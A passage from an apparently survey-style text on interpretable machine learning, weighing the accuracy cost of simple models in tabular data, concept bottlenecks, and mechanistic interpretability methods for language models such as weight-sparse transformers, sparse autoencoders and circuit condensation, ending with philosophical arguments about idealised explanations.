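Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that for most tabular problems with noisy outcomes, very small models perform about as well as black boxes. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he considered only linear models and CART trees. In a linear model, predicted risk must rise or fall steadily with age, but an offender's risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. CART chooses its splits one at a time rather than searching for the best tree overall, which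 would have been impossible on the computers of 1984. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper as simple, including curves and carefully optimised trees.

Rudin's best historical evidence comes from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and commented on Breiman's paper when it appeared. Hoadley found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. He then tried to capture interactions by adding small adjustments for overlapping groups of customers, but nothing improved on the single scorecard. The scorecard even slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Breiman dismissed this as an exception, while Rudin calls it the norm and cites similar results on newer credit data. His evidence is limited to one company and one data set, and the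 neural network was small by today's standards. A scorecard with 27 characteristics is also much longer than the explanations most loan applicants would want.

### Why many good models make a simple one likely

Breiman also supplied the idea that Rudin uses against him. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model f in a class whose error is close to the lowest in that class:

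error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

Here ε is the loss of accuracy that the user is willing to accept. Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. A large set should include whole neighbourhoods of similar functions, and complex functions often have simpler ones close to them, much as a wavy curve has a smoother curve running through it. A big enough neighbourhood therefore contains a simple function, which predicts almost as well as the best one because it belongs to the set.

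Noise makes the Rashomon set larger. In the original patient example, replacing the full model with the constant 0.2 raises the average squared error by only 0.01, so the constant is in the set for any ε of at least 0.01. Without noise, the same pattern would mean that patients with exactly one feature always fall ill and the others never do. The full model's error would then be zero, but the best additive model would be the constant 0.5, with an error of 0.25, so the set would include an additive model only if ε were at least 0.25.

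Noise also makes good models hard to tell apart. In the noisy version, the difference of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.01 in a test on 60 patients, and halving that error takes about 240 patients. An analyst with a small sample therefore has no solid reason to prefer the full model. According to Rudin, noise also makes complex models generalise worse, which leads analysts to choose simpler model classes anyway.

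The argument has two weak points. It assumes that simple functions come close to the complex ones, which is much of what Breiman denied. The constant model is in the set even though it doesn't resemble the full model at all. A small increase in average error can also hide a large practical loss. The full patient model has an AUC of 0.66 and the constant model only 0.5, so someone who accepted the extra 0.01 in average error would lose all ability to rank patients by risk.

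Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so its label involves no chance, and she accepts that very complex networks perform best in such fields.

### How explainable boosting machines work

The strongest simple models for tables are generalised additive models, or GAMs, which replace each straight line of a linear model with a curve. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that can also include a limited number of pairwise interactions:

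score(x) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), with the second sum over a few chosen pairs

For a yes/no outcome, the score is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the constant β₀ is −2, a patient's age adds 0.8 and their blood pressure adds 0.4. The total is −0.8, which corresponds to a risk of 31%. A doctor can read each contribution from a graph and check the sum by hand.

The training algorithm builds the curves gradually:

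1. Start with the same prediction for everyone.
2. Fit a tiny decision tree to the current errors, using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of its output to the model.
3. Do the same with each of the other features in turn, and repeat the cycle many times.
4. Add up all the trees for each feature to get a single curve.
5. Find the pairs of features that best explain the remaining errors, and fit a two-way table for each.

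XGBoost, a popular complex model, also adds up the outputs of many small trees, but each tree can combine several features, so the total doesn't separate into one curve per feature.

An EBM with a table for A and B reproduces the patient model exactly. It can't represent an interaction of three or more features, but tests by Ferrere and colleagues suggest such interactions often matter little in tabular data.

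### What the comparisons show

Early evidence favoured simple models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by David Hand, who found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, testing seven kinds of GAM against seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets, with 68,500 model runs in all. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This refutes the belief that only black boxes can be accurate, but their conclusion would still hold if complex models beat GAMs more often than they lost to them, or beat them by a lot on a few data sets.

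The loss in accuracy also depends on which simple model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for yes/no outcomes, on 216 real data sets. It included no black box, so its results show how much simple models differ from each other, not how much accuracy is lost by replacing a complex one. For numerical outcomes the differences were large. EBMs came first, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and linear models were near the bottom. A researcher who took linear regression as the simple option, as Breiman often did, would therefore overestimate the loss. For yes/no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead and most of the other methods performed about equally well.

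Billa and colleagues found that optimised trees were much smaller than ordinary ones but slightly less accurate. This goes against Rudin, who blames CART's B grade for prediction on its crude search, which implies that optimised trees should predict better. The optimised trees also took about 100 times as long to train, and the test's time limit may have reduced their accuracy.

Complex models have also improved. TabArena is a continuously updated benchmark of 51 tabular data sets, and the methods it covers include EBMs (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). TabArena rates methods by Elo, a system from chess that uses the gap between two methods' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other. A gap of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91% for the higher-rated method, and a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000 points (*TabPFN-3*, 2026).

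In the ratings that *TabArena* (2025) published, complex models held the top 14 places, with scores from 1,569 points down to 1,388. An EBM must have scored below 1,388, so the leader would be expected to beat it on at least 74% of data sets. The lead over EBMs has since grown. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *TabAbax* that their own model scored 1,676 points but ranked only 11th of 99. It is a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on artificial tables that makes predictions for a new table by reading its labelled rows, without further training. Most of the leading models of this kind are newer than the comparison by Kruschel and colleagues.

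These ratings don't contradict Rudin as clearly as they seem to, because Elo counts wins regardless of their size. Complex models can win most comparisons by margins that a hospital would hardly notice. TabArena also reports how much lower the best method's error is than a given model's, averaged over all data sets. In the 2025 ratings, this figure was 8.3% for both LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, and TabPFNv2, an early foundation model, although their Elo ratings differed by 118 points. For the overall leader it was 6.4%. If a model's AUC is 0.900, an error 6.4% lower means an AUC of about 0.906.

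### Kidneys from deceased donors

A study of kidney allocation shows where this loss of accuracy occurs. In the United States, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors are never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and if many patients' doctors refuse it, it deteriorates in the meantime. Coordinators can depart from this order to find a recipient quickly for a kidney that is hard to place, but this is unfair to the patients they skip.

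Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, trained models on data from 100,674 kidneys to predict whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set the penalty at 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and at 0.5 for needlessly removing an easy-to-place one. If p is the probability of early acceptance, the expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping the kidney in the order and 0.5·p for removing it, so the kidney should stay if p is at least 2/3.

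Their system has two readable parts, a CART tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. One rule covers kidneys with a very poor quality score, scarring in more than 20% of the filtering units, and damaged blood vessels. The researchers used separate data to calculate a 99% confidence interval for the acceptance rate under each rule. Each part recommends an action only if the whole interval is on one side of 2/3. If only one part makes a recommendation, the system follows it. If neither does, or if they disagree, XGBoost decides, standing in for a human expert.

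The rules decided 93.5% of cases in a test set of 21,574 kidneys. The average cost was 0.143, which is 9.1% higher than the 0.131 when XGBoost decided every case.

| Who recommended an action | Share of kidneys | Cost with XGBoost | Cost with this system | Share of the extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree and rules, in agreement | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 | 35% |
| Tree only | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 | 41% |
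| Rules only | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 | 24% |
| Neither, or in conflict | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0% |

About two thirds of the lost accuracy came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one part made a recommendation, most of which were of middling quality. For the best and worst kidneys, the two parts agreed about 94% of the time, and a simple rule was nearly as good as XGBoost.

The size of the loss also depends on how it is measured. The 9.1% increase in cost corresponds to a fall in accuracy of only about 1.4 percentage points. Among 2,738 kidneys of acceptable quality that were thrown away, the system flagged 1,920 for quick placement, 159 fewer than XGBoost.

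Even XGBoost was wrong 18.5% of the time. On a problem this noisy, Rudin's argument implies little or no accuracy gap between simple and complex models. Accuracy still rose with complexity, from 78.8% for the tree to 80.1% for the full random forest and 81.5% for XGBoost. The dataset is large enough to reveal small differences between models despite the noise. But Pollack and colleagues didn't test an EBM. Their only additive model was a logistic regression restricted to five features, while XGBoost could use all the features. A better simple model might have closed much of the gap.

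All of these figures measure how well the models predict past decisions about kidneys, not whether a transplant would have succeeded.

### Using the complex model only where it helps

The kidney system is a hybrid, which uses simple rules where they suffice and a complex model elsewhere. A hybrid's performance loss, compared with using the complex model alone, is the share of cases the simple model decides multiplied by its average disadvantage on those cases. The designer can therefore reduce the loss by giving the complex model the cases where the simple model does worst by comparison. When Pollack and colleagues required the tree and the rules to agree, the loss fell from 9.1% to 3.1%, but XGBoost then decided 20.6% of cases instead of 6.5%.

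Their system passes a case to the complex model when the rules are uncertain, but uncertainty isn't quite the right test. A complex model doesn't help when a case is uncertain because nobody could predict it. In other cases, the rules are confident but too coarse. For the kidneys where only the tree made a recommendation, XGBoost would have reduced the cost by 22%.

A hybrid doesn't need many rules. With seven forest rules instead of 80, the system still decided 89.2% of cases without XGBoost, and its average cost was slightly lower, probably because XGBoost decided more of the rest.

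The cases without a readable explanation are mostly the borderline ones, where a doctor or patient is most likely to ask for a reason. Hoadley's recipe avoids this drawback by giving every case a readable model. He recommended a medium-sized tree that sorts cases into groups, with a separate GAM for each group. This resembles the regional explanations described earlier, except that the regions make up the model itself.

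### Images and concept bottlenecks

An EBM is useless on raw images, because readers learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel, and that brightness has almost no predictive value. A simple model of an image first needs features that people can name.

A concept bottleneck model creates them in two steps. A neural network g turns the image x into scores for a list of named concepts, such as "red wing" or "narrowed joint". A simple model h, often a weighted sum, then predicts the label from these scores alone, so the prediction is h(g(x)). Developers need training images labeled with the concepts as well as the final answer. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that score and get a new prediction. However, only the second step is readable, because g is still a black box.

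The bottleneck loses accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. If two bird species match on every listed concept and are equally common, the model can identify only half of those birds correctly, however good its network is. Adding concepts reduces this loss but lengthens the explanation and requires more labelling.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced these models in 2020, tested them on photographs of 200 bird species. An ordinary network misidentified about 17.5% of the birds. A bottleneck model misidentified about 20% when its two parts were trained together and about 24% when they were trained separately. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models graded arthritis slightly better than the ordinary network. Networks have improved since then, so the gaps may differ today.

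The difference between 20% and 24% may come from leakage. When both parts learn together, the network can encode extra information in the concept scores. For example, a score of 0.83 instead of 0.80 for "red wing" might also encode something about the beak. This improves predictions, but the scores no longer represent only the concepts they are named after. Joint training may therefore recover some of the accuracy by making the explanation worse.

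Rudin and five co-authors are more optimistic in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). They write that many techniques make image networks much more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks, and cite the work of Koh and colleagues as one example. The knee results support this claim, but the bird results do not.

It may be better to lose some of this accuracy. A bottleneck without leakage would block unnamed signals, such as those that reveal race in X-rays, unless they affected the named concepts. But it would also block any unnamed sign of disease.

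### What predicts the loss, and what counts as simple

The loss tends to be small when outcomes are noisy, samples are modest and each feature is meaningful on its own. It tends to be large when a complicated combination of inputs almost completely determines the outcome, or when there is enough data for a complex model to learn fine detail. For numerical outcomes, Billa and colleagues found that all their methods perform about equally well if one feature is strongly correlated with the outcome. They also found that linear models do worse than short formulas, GAMs and trees when the relationship is far from linear, and that EBMs do worse when there are many features for the number of cases. For yes/no outcomes, they found no reliable way to predict which method would do best, so an analyst has to try several.

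Whether a simpler model loses any accuracy can depend on how one measures simplicity. A linear model and an EBM without interactions are equally simple by number of features if each uses 20. But if the EBM's curve for each feature has 100 steps, the EBM contains about 2,000 numbers and the linear model 21. Someone who counts features will say that the EBM gained accuracy without added complexity, and someone who counts numbers will disagree. Much of the disagreement between Breiman and Rudin is about how to measure simplicity.

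Other measures of simplicity change the ranking again. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas count the features a model uses, its interactions, and the effects that change direction, such as a risk that falls with age and then rises. They search for the best-performing models at each level of these counts. By this standard, hundreds of boosted trees are fairly simple if each tree uses only one feature, even though reading every tree would be tedious. Kruschel and colleagues' criteria gave decision trees a low interpretability score, which Billa and colleagues call counter-intuitive. Billa's team compared sizes only within a family of models, counting terms for linear models and nodes for trees.

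None of these measures includes whether the reader understands the features. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two data sets, one on telephone customers and one on smokers. They took the ten most predictive features, kept the five rated easiest to understand, and compared the resulting models with models built on the five most predictive features. They report that accuracy stayed high. Because both versions used five features, the comparison shows how much accuracy is lost by choosing familiar features, but not how much is lost by using so few.

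## What does it cost to make a language model simple enough to explain?

Making a language model simple enough to explain in detail takes a great deal of computing power or makes the explanation less faithful to the model. Researchers can train a simpler network from the start, but it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable ordinary one. They can also rewrite an existing network in simpler parts, but the new version doesn't match the original exactly, and they often have to repeat the work for each behaviour they want to explain.

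### Training a network with few connections

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Each connection in its network has a weight, a parameter that sets the connection's strength. In an ordinary (dense) network, almost every weight is nonzero, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

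In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to discourage this sharing by forcing most weights to zero. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

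The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, freezing every other part of the network at its average activity. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86%.

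The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights) as those of a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Removing just the circuit for a task from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and channels that each carry one number) and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark the model predicts. This explanation is short and deep, and it leaves out almost nothing that matters for the task.

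The explanation still covers only one task, closing strings. That task uses 9 of the 41 connections between the circuit's main components and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes mean the same thing across all the training data.

### A failure predicted from a circuit

The bracket-counting circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, and it determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head triggers the double bracket if the average is high enough.

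But the average falls as a list gets longer, even if the number of open brackets stays the same. In a 5-token list, two open brackets give an average of 0.4 if the list is nested, and one gives 0.2 if it is flat. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, lower than the flat list's. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with only one bracket. They also expected unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list to make the model predict two closing brackets. The full sparse model made both errors, and dense models of similar ability also made the long-list error.

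This is better evidence than a high fidelity score on familiar prompts, because the circuit predicted a specific mistake on new inputs and the mistake also appeared in other models. Many circuits in dense models fail even on variants of their own task. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They also had to merge some redundant parts of the bracket circuit to describe it so briefly.

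The fidelity test is also lenient because it freezes the parts outside the circuit at their average activity. A stricter test gives them any value they might take on ordinary text, and in early trials it was much harder to pass. Drori, who trained another weight-sparse model, titled a 2026 post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

### The price in computing power

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power for training would therefore get a sparse model about as capable as a dense one trained with 0.1% to 1% of that amount.

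Increasing sparsity in a network of fixed size makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fast because they move and multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks, so a program must either multiply mostly zeros or use the slower units. A special chip would help, but the wiring needed to carry any weight to any place would take up room that a chip built for solid blocks uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues think better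 software and training methods could narrow the gap but not close it. They conclude that their method won't produce an interpretable model as capable as the best models.

They hope to use sparse models to study dense ones instead. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two networks' internal activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models.

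### What the surviving weights do

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description of a single weight could hold across the full range of text the model was trained on. They switched off one weight at a time and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that identifies where in a text the weight matters. For example, one weight matters at the words "import" and "from".

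To pass, a description had to meet three conditions:

- Restoring the weight only where the description applies recovers at least 75% of the performance lost by switching it off.
- Restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%.
- The description applies to no more than half of the text.

The third condition rules out descriptions such as "this weight always matters". The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

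| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
| --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 12% to 31% for sparse models. Sparse training clearly makes single weights easier to describe, but even in the best model about 85% of the surviving weights have no reliable description. Some of these may have a role that the descriptions couldn't express, such as being active inside an open string, because the functions rarely depended on more than two or three neighbouring tokens.

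The descriptions also state when a weight matters, but not what it computes. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers. Its nine input weights have separate descriptions, several of which distinguish numbers with one, two or three digits. "Detects digits" would be a fair summary of the neuron, but it would leave out these differences.

### Rewriting an existing network

The second route starts with a trained dense network. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the activity at one point in the model as a combination of a few features from a long list. Let h be the original activity, a list of numbers. An encoder turns h into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and a decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

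‖h − D(z)‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of features. A higher λ gives shorter descriptions but worse reconstructions.

The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate even a feature that is plainly present. If a single feature has a true strength of a, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives an estimate z of a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Newer versions reduce this problem. One drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

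To measure how much the rewriting worsens the model's predictions, researchers replace the original activity with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model. They often report the share of the loss recovered, compared with deleting the activity. A high share can make the reconstruction seem better than it is. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the activity deleted and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 95% of the difference, but the extra loss of 0.4 means that the typical probability the model gives the right token has fallen by a third.

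A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a model but does not simplify the computation that comes next. Transcoders simplify a block of the network by predicting its output from its input, using a small number of features. Replacing the original blocks with transcoders produces a replacement model, a surrogate whose internal parts are meant to be readable. Errors in one block can then affect every later one. Like any post-hoc explanation, the replacement model leaves the original model's performance unchanged, but it does not explain any behaviour it fails to reproduce.

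In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this approach, which they call circuit tracing, to draw graphs of how features influence one another in models the company had released. Gao and colleagues point out that the graphs don't fully explain how attention heads choose which earlier tokens to use, and that the connections that hold across all prompts are so noisy that researchers get clean circuits only for one prompt at a time. So the replacement model, though a general surrogate, yields readable explanations only for particular prompts. Another method based on sparse autoencoders produced circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, far more than a person can read.

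Barez and colleagues note that methods of this kind can find readable features even where there is no superposition to undo, so readability alone doesn't show that the network itself uses those features.

### Retraining a network around one behaviour

A third method, which combines elements of the other two, changes an existing network slightly so that one behaviour depends on fewer connections. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, repeats four steps:

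1. Rank the remaining connections by their importance to the behaviour.
2. Cut the weakest, at first 30% of them at a time.
3. Train a small set of added parameters until the reduced network gives nearly the same output probabilities as the original.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the behaviour falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

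Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing, so lower is better.

Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model, the circuit was smaller than the one a leading standard method found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Repeating the search without the training step gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the gain came from changing the network, not from a better search. The reduction was about 18-fold for completing names and for continuing repeated sequences, but only 5-fold for grammatical agreement and 3-fold for Python documentation.

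Small circuits are easier to check. A computer can test all 8,192 subsets of a circuit with 13 edges, but a circuit with 400 edges has far too many subsets to test. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of 19 circuits and found that 11 of the circuits had no superfluous edges.

The method raised perplexity by a median of 9% on text not used in the procedure. This is a much smaller sacrifice than sparse training requires, but the benefit is also smaller. The method makes only the chosen behaviour easier to locate, so it has to be repeated for each new behaviour. Its edges also connect whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, and the edge count doesn't include what happens inside them. A three-edge circuit can therefore contain a lot of unexplained computation, whereas each of the nine edges in the string-closing circuit is a single weight.

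Retraining also makes it unclear whether the circuit explains the original model or the retrained one. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model in a median 96.5% of test cases. They also predicted the original model's mistakes better than equally small circuits from the unchanged model, with a median AUC of 0.894 against 0.645, but this comparison was possible in only 11 of the 32 combinations.

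Earlier researchers had described an algorithm for the names task in GPT-2 and the roles of 26 attention heads. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of them among those 26. It leaves out three of the eight backup heads, which mostly take over when the main ones fail. When Senthil Kumar changed a signal that the published algorithm uses, the condensed circuit's answer changed as the algorithm predicts in 93% of cases, compared with 64.5% for the original model. The retraining seems to have made the network fit the explanation better, perhaps by removing alternative routes that the original can still use.

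### Counting the whole explanation

Circuit size measures only part of an explanation's length, because a reader also has to learn what each part means. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose to count both:

explanation length = length of the decomposition + length of the interpretation

The decomposition lists the model's parts and how they connect, and the interpretation relates those parts to ideas the reader already has. Rewriting the model without changing its behaviour shortens the explanation only if it shortens the decomposition by more than it lengthens the interpretation.

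Suppose researchers replace 50 neurons with 500 features, which cuts the decomposition from 20,000 bits to 12,000. If explaining a neuron's meaning takes 100 bits and explaining a feature's takes 30, the interpretation grows from 5,000 bits to 15,000. Each feature is simpler to explain than a neuron, but the whole explanation grows from 25,000 bits to 27,000.

Sparse models look less simple when measured the same way. If one weight in 1,000 survives and the positions follow no pattern, recording the position of each surviving weight takes about 11 bits. A model with tens of thousands of surviving weights would also need tens of thousands of descriptions like those of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, each two to four lines of Python. Together, these would be a general explanation of all the weights, but one as long as a large computer program.

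The second term is hard to measure because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues note that researchers have had more success shortening the first term, and prove that doing so also shortens the whole explanation if the measure of simplicity ranks models in the same order as ease of interpretation does. Whether any practical measure meets this condition is an empirical question.

### Are language models too complex for mechanisms?

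Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability is unlikely to succeed. They write that language models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part explains. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits, since meteorologists don't trace every molecule either. Hendrycks helped develop this alternative, called representation engineering, so he has an interest in the question.

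The analogy is a better argument for choosing a level of explanation than for ruling out mechanisms. Weather forecasts use equations for how pressure, heat and moisture change in blocks of air. These equations describe a mechanism, but at a much larger scale than molecules. The useful parts of a language model may likewise be larger than neurons. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of small functions, each with only a few inputs. This offers some hope of finding such parts, but "manageable" means that the number grows no faster than a polynomial, which could still mean billions. The theorem also doesn't show that people would have names for the parts.

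Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone can compress a model of several terabytes into a paragraph. If it were possible, they argue, a far smaller model would have been enough. This is a sound objection to a general explanation that is both short and complete, and the earlier results on description length support it. It doesn't apply to a long explanation that people consult one part at a time, as an engineer consults an aircraft manual. A description of the string-closing circuit fits in a paragraph, even though a description of the whole network would not.

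Their most serious objection is that compression loses rare cases, where many of the dangers are. The backup heads missing from the condensed circuit are an example. But because the bracket circuit showed how the model arrives at its answer, and not only what it usually answers, it revealed a rare failure that ordinary tests could easily have missed. A short explanation of a mechanism can therefore cover unusual inputs that a short summary of behaviour would leave out. So far the evidence for this comes from very small models.

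Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the practical returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They cite a months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that produced a partial explanation, which worked less well when the question format changed slightly. They also cite Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after a simple baseline beat them at detecting harmful requests. Weight-sparse transformers and circuit condensation came later and weaken the claim that nothing works, but the complaint about scale remains because neither method has yet explained more than simple behaviours.

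### Can the valuable abilities be written as rules?

Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the stronger claim that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that readable rules can't capture. If a set of readable rules fully described a language model, the rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules written from interviews with experts. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist.

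The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. If the term means any set of rules, the failures of the 1980s don't show that all expert systems are weak, because people tried only rules that experts could state and programmers could write by hand. If the term means the systems people built, a complete set of rules for a language model doesn't have to be one of them, because it could contain billions of rules that no expert stated. A computer running a language model already follows explicit arithmetic instructions, and in principle a person could read every one.

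Cheng accepts that a sufficiently thick manual could in theory describe any skill, but says that writing one is impossible in practice. That makes the claim one about length, and historical evidence can't show how long the shortest useful manual would be. Even a valid proof that some abilities can't be described by rules wouldn't show that this is true of all valuable abilities. For example, closing strings correctly is valuable to a programmer, and nine connections in a model are enough to explain how it does this.

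Cheng also argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents language models from fully explaining themselves. The theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but it doesn't prevent a program from containing a complete description of itself. Programmers have written many programs that print their own source code. A model's account of itself may well be unreliable, but that has to be tested.

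Cheng's practical advice is close to that of the researchers whose work the argument seems to threaten. Cheng values interpretability research for narrowing the most dangerous blind spots rather than for explaining everything. Gao and colleagues likewise suggest saving computing power by training a bridged sparse model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests. They accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. Gauderis and colleagues consider the opposite conjecture, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned explanatory knowledge, but they don't claim to have proved it. The circuits found so far are too simple to show which view is right.

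## Does a simplified explanation give understanding?

A simplified explanation can give understanding if what it leaves out or distorts doesn't matter to the reader's question. Philosophers broadly accept this for science, but they disagree about whether popular explanations of complex models meet this condition. In experiments, users tend to like simple explanations and can predict a simple model better than a complicated one, but this doesn't make them better at noticing the model's mistakes.

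### The charge of rationalisation

Some critics think that a surrogate gives false reasons for a complex model's prediction, much as people rationalise a decision by later giving a more respectable reason than the one they acted on. In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues called such explanations "fool's gold" and said they produce only "ersatz understanding", because the reasons given need not be the actual reasons for the prediction.

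Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates the objection as an argument with three premises:

1. A surrogate works by a different calculation from the model it explains.
2. Its predictions sometimes differ from the model's.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably gives no significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the premises about the calculation and the predictions but rejects the one about understanding. He also thinks imperfect fidelity is unavoidable, because a surrogate that always matched the model could replace the model. His argument holds for general surrogates but not for local ones. In the patient example, "A raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3" is exact for every patient without B, but it can't replace the model because it gives no prediction for patients with B.

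Fleisher says people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can use its information about causal patterns. A causal pattern is a regularity in how one thing changes when someone changes another and holds everything else fixed. Such patterns can have exceptions, and understanding comes in degrees. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics understands why objects fall, though less well than a physicist who knows general relativity.

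### Useful falsehoods in science

An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood in a scientific model. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R as a constant. It treats the molecules as if they exerted no forces on one another. They do, and a more accurate equation allows for this with a series of corrections:

PV/(nRT) = 1 + β·(n/V) + γ·(n/V)² + …

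For carbon dioxide at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the β term changes the result by only about 0.5%. This change grows in proportion to density, so at ten times the density it is about 5%. Anyone who knows this can tell when the simple law is good enough.

Fleisher also describes a model of vampire bats, which feed blood to other bats that found none. Biologists treat this as a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to help each other. The biologists assume that the bats always meet in pairs, reproduce without sex and belong to an infinite population. These assumptions are all false, and some of the omitted factors affect how sharing evolves. Biologists omit them to isolate one pattern, which is that helping benefits the helper in the long run if others return the favour.

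According to Fleisher, idealisations have three benefits, and LIME has all of them:

- Simplification: people can follow the model. LIME's linear formula is simple enough to work out by hand.
- Flagging: the model makes clear which factors don't matter. The gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero, and LIME greys out the unimportant parts of an image.
- Focus: the model suppresses some real influences so that others stand out, like the bat model. LIME concentrates on small changes to a case, which are the ones a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make.

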